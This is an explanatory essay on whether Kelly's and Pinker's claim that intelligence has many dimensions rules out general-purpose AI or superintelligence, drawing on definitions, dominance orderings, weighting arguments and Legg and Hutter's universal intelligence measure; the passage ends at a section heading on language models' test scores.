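# Whether "intelligence is multidimensional" conflicts with the existence of general-purpose AI

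## What did Kelly and Pinker claim?

In 2017 Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who co-founded the magazine Wired, argued that minds differ along many dimensions, that nobody can therefore rank them from lower to higher, and that superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) is a myth. He was objecting to the common view that intelligence is a single quantity, which a dog has some of, a child has more of, and a future machine might have more of than anyone alive. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made a related case in 2018. Both were answering people who feared that machines would surpass humanity and perhaps destroy it, but they also made broader claims. Kelly predicted that no future AI would be general-purpose, and Pinker doubted that the notion of a general intelligence made sense at all. Within a few years the public was using single programs that write essays, answer questions and do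 homework in most school subjects. Whether those programs refute Kelly and Pinker depends on which of their claims is being considered.

### Language models, general-purpose AI, AGI and superintelligence

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a passage will continue. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) called OpenAI's model GPT-3 "just a text-prediction engine", a description he thought both its admirers and its critics could accept. Prediction has many uses. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, reports that ChatGPT, the first chatbot of this kind that was easily accessible to the public, wrote essays and rap lyrics, imitated famous authors and generated convincing peer reviews of scientific papers. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are later examples of such chatbots.

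General-purpose AI is a wider category, and the European Union's AI Act defines it by breadth. Under *Article 3*, a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". A general-purpose AI system is a product built on such a model that can serve a variety of purposes. The definition doesn't require the model to do every task, match a human at any of them, or beat a program made for one of them. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* cites the law's explanatory recitals, which give large generative models as the typical case. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetical operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. But the computing threshold is a proxy for breadth, so a model above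 it can fall outside the category if it lacks generality, and a model below it can fall inside.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means something more demanding, an AI that can do the full range of things a human mind can do. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, describes it as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes to measure them with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions. It objects that Hassabis's wording leaves out physical tasks such as locomotion, and that the well-educated adult is a poor standard because human cognition is not general "in any meaningful way". Kelly had also denied that human cognition is general,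 nine years earlier. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the well-educated adult standard also leaves open whether performance that depends on prompting should count.

Superintelligence is a higher standard still. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both definitions compare the machine with people field by field, and neither requires omniscience or unlimited powers, which matters when Kelly and Pinker describe the idea they are attacking.

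### Kelly's five heresies

Kelly's essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his site The Technium, starts with a question audiences kept asking him, which was whether computers will become so much smarter than people that they take all the jobs and humans go extinct. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates thought this was a serious possibility. Kelly identified five assumptions that he thought the scenario depended on, said he found no evidence for any of them, and countered with five "heresies" that he thought had more evidence.

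| Assumption Kelly attacked | Heresy he offered |
|---|---|
| AI is already overtaking people, and at an exponential rate | Intelligence has more than one dimension, which makes "smarter than humans" meaningless |
| Engineers will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like the human one | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs will not be either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will constrain any attempt to reproduce human thinking in another medium |
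| Intelligence can grow without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are finite |
| An exploding superintelligence could solve most human problems | Intelligence is one factor in progress among several |

The rows do not match up perfectly, because Kelly actually answers the assumption about exponential growth in his discussion of limits. He reports asking many AI experts for evidence that machine performance doubles at regular intervals, and says they had none. He argues that the effort going into AI, rather than its performance, was growing exponentially.

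The essay relies mostly on the heresy about dimensions. Kelly objected to a graph in Bostrom's book that showed intelligence rising along a single axis from a small animal to a genius, like loudness in decibels. He compared it to the old ladder of evolution, which ranked fish below reptiles, reptiles below mammals, and humans at the top. Biologists can now draw the descent of species as a disk that branches outward from the earliest life, with all living species on the rim and equally evolved. Kelly wanted to redraw minds in a similar way. He reasoned that if a single scale existed, somebody should be able to rank a parrot, an octopus, a horse and a gorilla on it, but scientists have no such ranking. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, but it also has other abilities that are dim by human standards. Kelly made the same argument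 about machines. A calculator is already "a genius in math" and Google's memory exceeds any person's, yet people do not call Google a superhuman AI, because they can still do many things better than it can.

His denial that humans are general-purpose follows from the same view. He argued that human minds occupy one corner of the space of all possible minds and are a very specific product of evolution on one planet. He granted that engineers could imagine "and even invent" a mind like a Swiss-army knife, but said it would do a number of things passably and none of them very well, because no design can be the best on every dimension.

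Kelly's heresy about silicon responds to the principle that any universal computer can carry out any computation that another can, given unlimited memory and time. Kelly answered that no real machine has unlimited memory or time, and that once speed matters, different hardware will be good at different kinds of thinking. He concluded that a really humanlike mind would need something like living tissue, and that the closer engineers came to that, the cheaper it would be just to make a human, "something we can do in nine months".

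By "dimensions of intelligence are not infinite", Kelly meant that each ability has a limit, not that the number of dimensions is finite. He asked why that limit should not be at or near the human level. In his last heresy, he attacked what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that learning how cells age, for example, also requires experiments, which take as long as the cells take to age.

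Kelly expected many hundreds of new "extra-human" species of thinking that would surpass people on some dimensions and work alongside them. He also conceded, "I could be wrong about these claims". He allowed that somebody might discover a universal metric for intelligence, or discover that intelligence is infinite in every direction, and he thought a runaway AI "singularity" was highly unlikely but not impossible. Kiledjian (2025), in *AI as Alien Intelligence*, reports that in an October 2025 essay, "Artificial Intelligences, So Far", Kelly still regards the difference between machine and human thinking as the technology's chief benefit.

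### Pinker's contraption of gadgets

Pinker made his version of the argument in his book *Enlightenment Now*, and Popular Science published an adaptation, *We're told to fear robots*, in the spring of 2018. He accused people who fear a robot uprising of two fallacies: confusing being smart with wanting something, and thinking of intelligence as "a boundless continuum of potency", an elixir that solves any problem and attains any goal.

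Pinker instead described intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", by which he meant software modules that hold or acquire knowledge of how to pursue particular goals in particular domains. People are equipped to find food, win friends, charm mates and bring up children. Programmers may set computers some of the same problems as people, such as recognising faces, but not others, such as charming mates, and may add some that no human can solve, such as simulating the climate. Each problem requires its own kind of knowledge. On this account, it makes no sense to ask when an AI will "exceed human-level intelligence", and Pinker called the concept of AGI "barely coherent".

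Pinker's point about gadgets rests on a view about knowledge. He contrasted any real knower with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and calculates the rest of history from them. Real knowers have to learn about a messy world "one domain at a time", by proposing explanations and testing them. Reading the whole internet would not get around this, since the data are finite and there is no end of things to know. *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his chapter in the collection *Possible Minds* about a year later, kept both phrases and added that the pace of events in the physical world limits how fast such learning can go. He also made clear there that he does not object to machine intelligence as such, calling AI an "existence proof" that knowledge, reason and purpose can arise from information, computation and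 control, without a soul or special tissue.

Pinker stated his view most briefly in 2022, in the exchange that Aaronson hosted about whether bigger language models would lead to AGI. He called "general intelligence" meaningless, except as the statistical factor in IQ scores, which he regards as a variable and not a mechanism. He said that definitions of AGI are either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", or mystical, and that no logician had ever set out what a general intelligence would be. He defined intelligence as something like "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment", which makes it depend on both the goal and the environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and a strategy that suits professional rules may fail under college rules. He argued that goals have to come from outside,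 because no goal is intelligent or stupid in itself, and that no physical system foresees every regularity of the world it lives in. Pinker concluded that "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and that the future holds "better and better gadgets".

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence either, but he offered an example: an AI that would think whatever Albert Einstein would have thought, a thousand times faster. He said nearly everyone would call that superintelligent, so the remaining question was one of engineering. Pinker rejected the example, replying that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein" and citing Einstein's views on quantum mechanics and world government. He argued that a brilliant mind does particular things in particular ways, and that speeding it up does not make it good at everything.

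Pinker kept his position after ChatGPT's release. *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him in February 2023 calling AGI incoherent in the way a "general machine" is incoherent. He said that people now have, and probably always will have, "devices that exceed humans in some challenges and not in others".

### Where the two men differ

Readers tend to cite Kelly and Pinker together, and both argue against the same idea. But Kelly describes a space of minds and says little about how any of them works, beyond borrowing a phrase about societies of mind from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Pinker starts with the modules inside a mind and the knowledge they contain, and says less about ranking. A person could accept Kelly's space and still think that each mind in it runs on one uniform mechanism, or accept Pinker's modules and still add up their scores into a total.

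They also disagree about what mistake believers in superhuman AI are making. Kelly thinks they have the evidence wrong, so he can give odds and say what would change his mind. Pinker mainly objects that the concept is too confused to be given odds, which makes his position harder to test. His 2023 remark about devices is a prediction, but even a very broad AI might not refute it, because it could still fall short of humans in some challenges.

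Only Kelly claims that generalists must lose. Pinker asked in 2022 who would care whether the best driving program was also a good babysitter, which questions the point of building a generalist but not how well it would perform. They also differ somewhat on human generality. Kelly flatly denies it. Pinker lists the pursuits that human gadgets serve, yet in Popular Science he also repeats, as something that "still holds", a NASA report's old joke that man is the cheapest "all-purpose computer system" that unskilled labour can mass-produce. A joke is weak evidence, but the idea of an all-purpose system made of many gadgets is coherent, and Pinker apparently has no trouble seeing people that way.

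### Six claims in one argument

Six separate claims run through these texts. They differ in what kind of claim they are, and so in what could show them false.

| Claim | A phrase for it | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-single-scale: minds differ along many dimensions, so no one can rank them all from less to more intelligent | Kelly: "there is no ladder of intelligence" | Empirical in its first half, conceptual in the "so" | One measure that puts parrots, squirrels, people and programs in the same order whichever ability the tester picks |
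| No-universal-learner: no system can learn or do everything, and humans do not either | Kelly: "there is no general purpose state" | Mathematical for learners at large, empirical for humans | A proof that some learner succeeds on every possible problem; evidence that people can learn whatever anything can learn |
| Specialists-win: a system for many things does each of them worse than a system for that one thing | Kelly: "You can't have a general multi-purpose unit outperform specialized functions" | Empirical, though Kelly states it as an engineering law | A many-purpose system that beats the best purpose-built one at its own task |
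| Separate-mechanisms: intelligence is a collection of distinct mechanisms, each with knowledge of its own domain | Pinker: "a contraption of gadgets" | Empirical | A single mechanism, with no parts reserved for particular domains, that performs well in unrelated ones |
| No-general-AI forecast: none of the AIs to come will be general-purpose | Kelly: "none that will be general purpose" | Empirical, a prediction | One AI system that competently does a wide range of distinct tasks |
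| No-unbounded-superintelligence: intelligence has limits and cannot by itself solve every problem | Kelly: "none of them infinite in any dimension" | Empirical | An ability that keeps rising with no sign of levelling off; a major scientific problem that yields to thought alone, without new data |

Some of these claims are harder to test than others. The claim that specialists beat generalists can be tested only if both sides agree on how much data, computing power and effort each competitor may use. Otherwise, if a generalist beats today's best chess program, a defender can always reply that somebody could build a better chess program. The claim that intelligence consists of separate mechanisms depends on the level at which one counts them, since a brain is one organ, many regions or billions of cells. Nobody could ever observe unlimited intelligence, because observation can show at most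 that intelligence has not reached a limit yet.

The ambiguity of "general purpose" in Kelly's forecast matters more than any of these problems. Kelly describes what he thinks is impossible as "an intelligence that maximizes all modes of thinking". If "general purpose" means that, the forecast nearly restates his point about trade-offs, and a merely broad AI would not contradict it. If it means competence across a wide range of tasks, as in the AI Act, the forecast is much bolder. Kelly's text gives some support to each reading. In favor of the first, he says engineers could invent a Swiss-army mind, which would be general-purpose in the AI Act's sense if "okay" amounts to competent. His list of possible future minds also includes "a general problem-solving mind, but without any self-awareness". In favor of the second, he opens his discussion with the belief that humans have general-purpose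 minds, and people who hold that belief do not usually mean that humans are the best at everything.

### Why the claims stand or fall separately

Kelly's claim that intelligence has many dimensions does not imply all his other claims, as a few imaginary machines show. This is easy to miss because he presents the claims together.

Suppose a firm sells an office assistant that competently drafts contracts, fixes code, translates Turkish and explains blood tests, but cannot drive or cook. For each of its jobs, there is a specialized program that does better. The assistant consists of four hundred separate modules with a switchboard in front, and its makers have found that none of the modules improves past a certain point. This machine fits the no-single-scale claim, since it beats a chess program at contracts and loses to it at chess. It is also not a universal learner, specialists beat it,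 its mechanisms are separate, and its abilities are bounded. Yet it is general-purpose in the AI Act's sense. Five of the six claims can therefore be true while the forecast is false, so evidence for those five cannot establish the forecast.

The forecast can also come true if the claim about scales is false. If the only minds were chess programs that differed only in strength, a single rating would rank them all, and none would be general-purpose.

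Suppose a single network learns law, medicine and programming together, with no part set aside for any of them, and practice in each subject improves the others so much that the network beats every specialist in all three. The specialists-win and separate-mechanisms claims both fail for this network. But it may still be very bad at music, and a similar network trained on scores and recordings may do better at music and worse at law, so that neither ranks above the other. A uniform network that only predicts protein shapes separates the claims in another way, because it has no separate mechanisms for different domains but is still narrow enough to fit Kelly's view.

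The no-universal-learner and no-unbounded-superintelligence claims are the most closely related. If no system can do everything, then intelligence cannot solve every problem, which is half of the claim about limits. The other half, that intelligence has a ceiling, doesn't follow, because a theorem-prover might keep improving at mathematics forever and never learn to recognise a face. Limits on progress also don't rule out a universal learner. A system that could master any subject, given the data, would still have to wait years for the data in a field like cell biology.

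Whether intelligence has a limit is a separate question from whether it has a single scale, since a single scale could have a maximum and each of many dimensions could be unlimited. Kelly half-acknowledges this when he asks where the limit of intelligence lies while "setting aside the recurring problem of a single dimension". Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from the university's centre for technology policy, argues that superintelligence could exist even if all five heresies were true, because it would only have to outperform people, not be humanlike or limitless. Taken literally, Kelly's heresy about dimensions makes "smarter than humans" meaningless, so "outperform" here has to mean doing better at particular tasks, which is how Bostrom's definition works. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* identifies the one prediction that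 a believer in many dimensions cannot consistently make, which is that intelligence as a whole will grow exponentially. Without a linear ordering of minds, there is no single quantity to plot on the curve, though each separate ability could still grow exponentially.

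## If intelligence has many dimensions, can one mind be smarter than another?

One mind can be smarter than another even if intelligence has many dimensions, because it can be better on all of them. Kelly overlooked this case when he concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Ed Felten, the computer scientist who wrote Princeton CITP's reply to Kelly, treated the premise and the conclusion as separate claims and took a position only on the conclusion. He left the premise open because, although AI engineers had mostly built separate solutions to separate problems, he thought somebody might unify them later.

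Felten rejected the conclusion with an example from baseball. A center fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit with accuracy and power. These are different skills, yet every major league center fielder is far better at the position than Felten, because each beats him at every skill.

### Total orders, partial orders and dominance

In mathematics, a total order ranks any two different items, as size ranks the whole numbers. A partial order can leave some pairs unranked. Kelly's own picture of evolution is a partial order, because no living animal on his disk of species ranks above another, but every animal comes after its ancestors.

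Felten's example relies on a partial order called dominance. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Philosophers who study value call the corresponding rule Strong Pareto, and Hedden and Muñoz hold in *Dimensions of Value* that any systematic account of how separate dimensions bear on overall betterness must start with it. The rule needs no common unit. If one player is ahead on both running speed and throwing, it doesn't matter how many points of speed are worth one point of throwing.

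If Kelly is right that scientists have neither a ranking of animal minds nor a single metric for them, there is no known ranking of all minds. But one mind may still be clearly smarter than another in some pairs. The missing metric is a smaller problem than the missing ranking, because we can rank two things without measuring the difference between them. *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who finds oatmeal clearly better than cereal but has no idea by how much.

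A commenter on Felten's post pointed out a weakness in the baseball example. People know the component skills of a center fielder and can measure them, but there is no agreed list for intelligence. This matters because a verdict of dominance would be overturned if the list left out even one ability on which the loser is ahead.

### What weights can and cannot settle

Most pairs of minds will not be as lopsided as Felten and a professional. Ranking them requires a decision about how much each ability counts. Suppose three minds have these scores on two abilities:

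| Mind | Planning | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 6 |

If planning has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and memory has the remaining weight, 1 − *w*, then C's total exceeds B's by 4*w* + (1 − *w*), which is positive for any *w* in that range. A judge will therefore prefer C even if they care almost entirely about memory or almost entirely about planning.

Whether A or B ranks higher depends on *w*, the weight given to planning. A's total is 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*), or 3 + 6*w*, while B's is always 5, so A scores higher only if *w* is above 1/3. Two judges who weight planning differently could agree on every fact about A and B and still disagree about which is smarter.

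For any number of abilities, if one mind is at least as good as another at everything and better at something, it has a higher weighted score under every set of positive weights. If each mind is better than the other at something, either can score higher, depending on the weights, because putting nearly all the weight on one ability gives the higher score to the mind that is better at it.

Another problem is that the result can depend on the units. Suppose the tester doubles all the memory scores, so that A has 6 and B has 10. Nobody's memory has changed, but A now wins only if planning has a weight above 1/2. Doubling the scores doesn't affect dominance, which depends only on their order on each ability. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* discusses a harder case, in which some dimensions yield quantities and others only rankings. It draws on a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya,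 which shows that some plausible-looking rules for combining such dimensions contradict one another.

Still, people often compare minds when neither is at least as good as the other on every dimension, and their comparisons aren't always arbitrary. If everyone thinks planning deserves a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, A beats B under every weighting they would defend, although B has the better memory. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, analyse comparative words in roughly this way. On their analysis, whether one thing is "more F" than another depends on a function that combines their standings on several dimensions. Much everyday use of "smarter" probably works like this. Kelly's squirrel has the better memory for acorns, but few people would choose weights that put it ahead of a human overall.

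An argument by the philosopher Ruth Chang, retold by Rabinowicz (2010), helps to defend such comparisons. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems the better artist. Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a hack named Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is plainly a better artist than Talentlessi, even though they worked in different arts and Talentlessi may well have been the better sculptor. Chang uses the series to argue that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too, which is controversial. The judgment that Mozart is better than Talentlessi is much less controversial, and it is enough to show that a comparison can make sense when neither side is better in every respect.

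### How often one mind dominates another

Felten's reply would be correct but of little use if one mind almost never dominated another. How often that happens depends on the number of abilities and how strongly they correlate. Suppose two minds are drawn at random from one population and compared on ten independent abilities, with normally distributed scores on each. The first mind has an even chance of leading on each ability, so its chance of leading on all ten is 1/2<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024. The second mind has the same chance, so the probability that either dominates is 1 in 512.

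One of two minds is much more likely to lead on all ten abilities if the abilities are positively correlated. If every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step, the chance is 2 in 11, or about 18%. We can treat each score as the sum of two equally variable parts, one common to all of a mind's abilities and one specific to that ability. The first mind's lead on any ability is then a common difference plus a specific difference. It leads on all ten if the common difference with its sign reversed is smaller than all ten specific differences. These eleven numbers are independent and come from the same bell curve, so each is equally likely to be the smallest. The first mind therefore has a 1/11 chance of leading on all ten, and so does the second.

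The gap widens as the number of abilities grows. With a hundred independent abilities, the chance that either mind dominates is 1 in 2<sup>99</sup>, which is effectively zero. With a hundred abilities that correlate at 0.5, it is 2 in 101. *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (2020) proves bounds showing that the chance shrinks even more slowly when correlations are above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8, it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of abilities, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many abilities. Knowing only that intelligence has many dimensions therefore tells us little about whether minds can be ranked. The correlations between abilities matter at least as much, and they can only be found by measurement.

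The comparisons so far are between two minds from the same population, but the argument about superhuman AI is about a mind from outside it. A mind exactly three standard deviations above the human average on each of ten independent abilities is ahead of about 99.87% of people on each one, and ahead of a randomly chosen person on all ten 98.7% of the time. If the stronger mind instead comes from a population with the same spread but an average three standard deviations higher, it will sometimes be weaker than its peers on some ability, and the figure drops to 84%. So even when abilities are uncorrelated, a mind with a large enough lead will usually be better on all of them.

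But dominating a random person is much easier than dominating everybody. In a world of eight billion, the 1.3% of people who beat the first of these minds on at least one ability would number over 100 million. If the bell curve held that far out, about eighty people would still beat a mind six standard deviations above average on every ability at something. Kelly's forecast that "no one entity will do all we do better" is ambiguous, because "we" could mean a typical person or the best human at each task, who is much harder to beat.

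### Superintelligence as a comparison domain by domain

Definitions of superintelligence generally require something close to dominance, judged one field at a time. Bostrom's 2014 definition covers "virtually all" domains, so it permits a few exceptions, but it requires a mind to "greatly" exceed human performance, whereas dominance would accept a narrow margin. Neither condition involves adding up scores across domains.

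Wilks (2019) quotes a looser version from the same book, about intellects that outperform the best human minds "across many very general cognitive domains", and reports that Bostrom admits it is vague. Wilks explains that the definition must include several domains because computers have long beaten people in narrow ones such as arithmetic and chess.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, comes closer to strict dominance. His definition requires that, in every cognitive domain, a system either outperform all humans by a significant margin or perform as well as possible. The second option covers games like tic-tac-toe, where perfect play guarantees at least a draw but cannot beat a competent opponent. Under this definition, "smarter than humans" is demanding but has a clear meaning, provided someone can specify the domains.

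Kelly's complaint about Bostrom did have some basis. Besides the graph with a single axis, the book describes a machine that starts below a "human baseline", reaches it, and later matches the intellectual capability of all humanity combined, which sounds like movement along a line. Yet Bostrom also wrote that AI in 2014 was far below the baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". That can be true even if no single way of weighting different abilities is correct, as long as all reasonable weightings agree. According to *Superintelligence 5*, one of a series of reading guides to the book, he also distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence and expects each to suit different tasks: minds that are superior in speed, minds made of many smaller minds working together, and minds that are superior in quality.

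### Legg and Hutter's single scale

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made the best-known attempt to put all possible minds on one scale. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both AI researchers, began with an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then gave each part of it a mathematical form. An agent is anything that takes actions and receives observations and rewards in return. An environment is any computable rule that produces those observations and rewards, with a total reward of at most 1. Chess can be an environment, and so can a game of guessing coin tosses. The score of an agent π is

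Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and the sum runs over every computable environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

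Some such weighting is unavoidable, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter chose to favor simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They pointed out that IQ tests already reward this preference. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58 next.

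The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which actions have paid off scores higher, and one whose table also covers earlier steps scores higher still, because it can do well in an environment that rewards alternating between two actions. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores below the basic table-keeper, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer can run, scores highest. Legg and Hutter could not say where humans would rank. They wondered whether humans, whose brains are adapted to human senses, might score no higher than some learning algorithms.

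Nobody can compute the score exactly either, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on estimating it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test was not straightforward. This difficulty of measurement would not by itself make the scale arbitrary.

The serious problem is that K is a program length, which depends on the computer that runs the program. Legg and Hutter call this computer the reference machine. Suppose an engineer designs a reference machine on which the single bit 0 means "chess" and every other program starts with a 1. Chess now has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have less than that. If Deep Blue collects nearly all the reward available in chess, it overtakes a table-keeper that collects almost none there, even though neither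 agent has changed.

In 2007, Legg and Hutter wrote that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. When mathematicians use K to measure the complexity of long strings, switching machines adds at most a constant number of bits, which they can usually ignore. But the intelligence formula puts that constant in an exponent, so a difference of ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

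Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that for any version of AIXI, there is a choice of weights under which it scores close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. They took the first action that AIXI chooses, defined an environment that gives zero reward forever after that action and maximum reward forever after any other, and put nearly all the weight on that environment. They also showed that, with suitable weights, any computable behavior, including doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had co-invented, is entirely subjective.

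They also called the machines in these proofs unnatural, which leaves open the possibility of finding a natural one. But they reported that Markus Müller had tried to find one in 2010 and failed, and that if we ask for a machine close to some standard machine, we still have to choose the standard. The preference for simplicity is itself disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

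Dropping the weights and relying on dominance doesn't produce a usable scale either. Leike and Hutter proved that, over all computable environments, no agent dominates any other. If two agents behave differently, one can define an environment that rewards the first agent forever for its choice at the point where they first differ and punishes the second for its choice, and another environment that does the reverse. This is the strongest mathematical support for Kelly, since it means that even a hopeless agent does better than a brilliant one somewhere. But the environments in the proof exist only to reward one arbitrary choice, and few people would count failure in them as a lack of intelligence. Felten's center fielders would lose their dominance over him in the same way if the rules of baseball were changed to award him runs regardless of how he played.

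*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) takes a third approach, treating environments as voters. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. With finitely many voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem applies: any rule that respects unanimous votes and ranks two options without regard to a third must let a single voter decide everything. The ranking would then depend on one environment, which is a poor test of intelligence because an agent that ignores its surroundings and recites the right moves from memory can match any other agent there. With infinitely many voters, there are rules that don't let one voter decide everything, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can write down a concrete one. Weighted sums like Legg and Hutter's avoid Arrow's theorem by counting how much more reward one agent earns than the other, but somebody has to choose the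 weights.

### General intelligence without a scale

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel state Kelly's view most carefully, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They argue against what they call the linear model, which ranks all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. The model places narrow AI, such as chess programs, below humans, AGI level with them, and superintelligence above them.

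Chilson and Schwitzgebel first object to using "human-level" as a mark on the scale. The mark shifts, because people stop treating an achievement such as chess as a sign of intelligence once machines manage it. It also privileges one species, and they ask why apes are not the standard, since apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. And it is vague, because someone would have to list the types of task, weight them and combine the results. If one way of doing this gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they argue, another that is about equally plausible will always give a very different number.

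If a single capacity drove performance on every task, testers could measure it directly, which could solve much of this problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a capacity exists. Like the psychologist Howard Gardner, they think people are predisposed to a variety of specific intellectual operations. They note that picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it is far from clear that this draws on the same capacity as solving verbal puzzles. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but they think this obviously does not establish human-level AGI. Even if skill at such puzzles correlates with wider abilities in people, that is a correlation within a single species.

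They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it works across a broader range of both. This is nearly Legg and Hutter's informal definition, which they cite, but without the weights. They do not conclude that general intelligence is a myth. In their sense, it comes in degrees along a huge number of dimensions, and nothing finite has all of it. Humans, for example, fail at almost all their plans in interstellar space or the deep sea, and cannot communicate with dolphins by echolocation. On this account, language models are more general than chess programs but arguably still considerably narrower than people.

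That last comparison shows that one can reject the scale and still accept some rankings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Their argument about rival models also leaves room for some rankings, because two plausible models can disagree about a pair of minds only if each mind is better at some task. If one mind were better at every task, every model that gives higher scores for better performance would rank it first, whatever numbers the model used.

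They would still drop the labels narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence because, they argue, every intelligence is narrow in some ways and there is no sharp break between narrow and general. The lack of a sharp break seems too weak a reason to drop the labels. There is no sharp break between short and tall people either, but the words are still useful for anyone who is clearly one or the other. A law or forecast about general-purpose AI can likewise be useful despite borderline cases.

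Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the term "strange intelligence" for the mixture of abilities they expect from AI, which would be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, with odd failures even where it is strong. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls such mixtures savant systems and warns that people who wait for a humanlike stage before superintelligence may be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that an image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but that this alone does not prove it lacks intelligence, any more than optical illusions prove that humans do. By the same reasoning, an excellent score on one kind of test cannot establish broad ability.

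### What survives of Kelly's claim

Kelly was right that nobody has a scale for all minds that is free of arbitrary choices, and the work on Legg and Hutter's measure suggests that more data alone would not provide one. But he was wrong to conclude that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. The phrase has a clear meaning when one mind leads on every ability that matters to the people asking, and a reasonably clear one when every weighting of those abilities they would defend puts the same mind ahead. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made a similar point against Kelly using the example of chimpanzees, which may beat people at some memory tasks.

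Kelly's remaining claim is a prediction that no single machine will do better than humans at everything humans do. On The Technium, he supported it by comparing minds with muscles. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine beats an average human at every physical task. This is a reason to expect that machines will be better at some mental tasks than others, though it depends on whether engineers build thinking machines for single jobs, as they did cranes and lathes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar prediction because brains and computers have different architectures. Felten also expected a long period in which humans and machines would each be better at some things, but thought that machines would pass people on more and more dimensions, with no single date on which they became smarter.

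Kelly's later essays still treat intelligence as multidimensional but put less weight on the word "meaningless". In September 2025, The Technium's *The Periodic Table of Cognition* described intelligence as a compound of perhaps dozens or hundreds of elements and offered a provisional chart of 49, drawn up with ChatGPT's help. Five months later, *Three Modes of Cognition*, also in The Technium, reduced the main components of human intelligence to knowledge reasoning, a sense of the physical world, and continuous learning. Kelly wrote that the book-smartness of language models already "greatly exceeds the capabilities of humans", but that they lacked the other two components. This compares machines with people one dimension at a time, and if each comparison makes sense, so does the idea of a machine that is ahead on all three.

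## Do language models' test scores vary along one dimension or many?

Most of the variation in language models' test scores lies along one dimension. A model that beats another at school mathematics will usually beat it at programming and at questions about law too. This dimension's share of the variation depends on which models and tests researchers include, and they disagree about what causes the dimension. The pattern matters for Kelly's argument because the more strongly abilities correlate, the more often one mind can be better than another at everything.

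### The general factor in people and other animals

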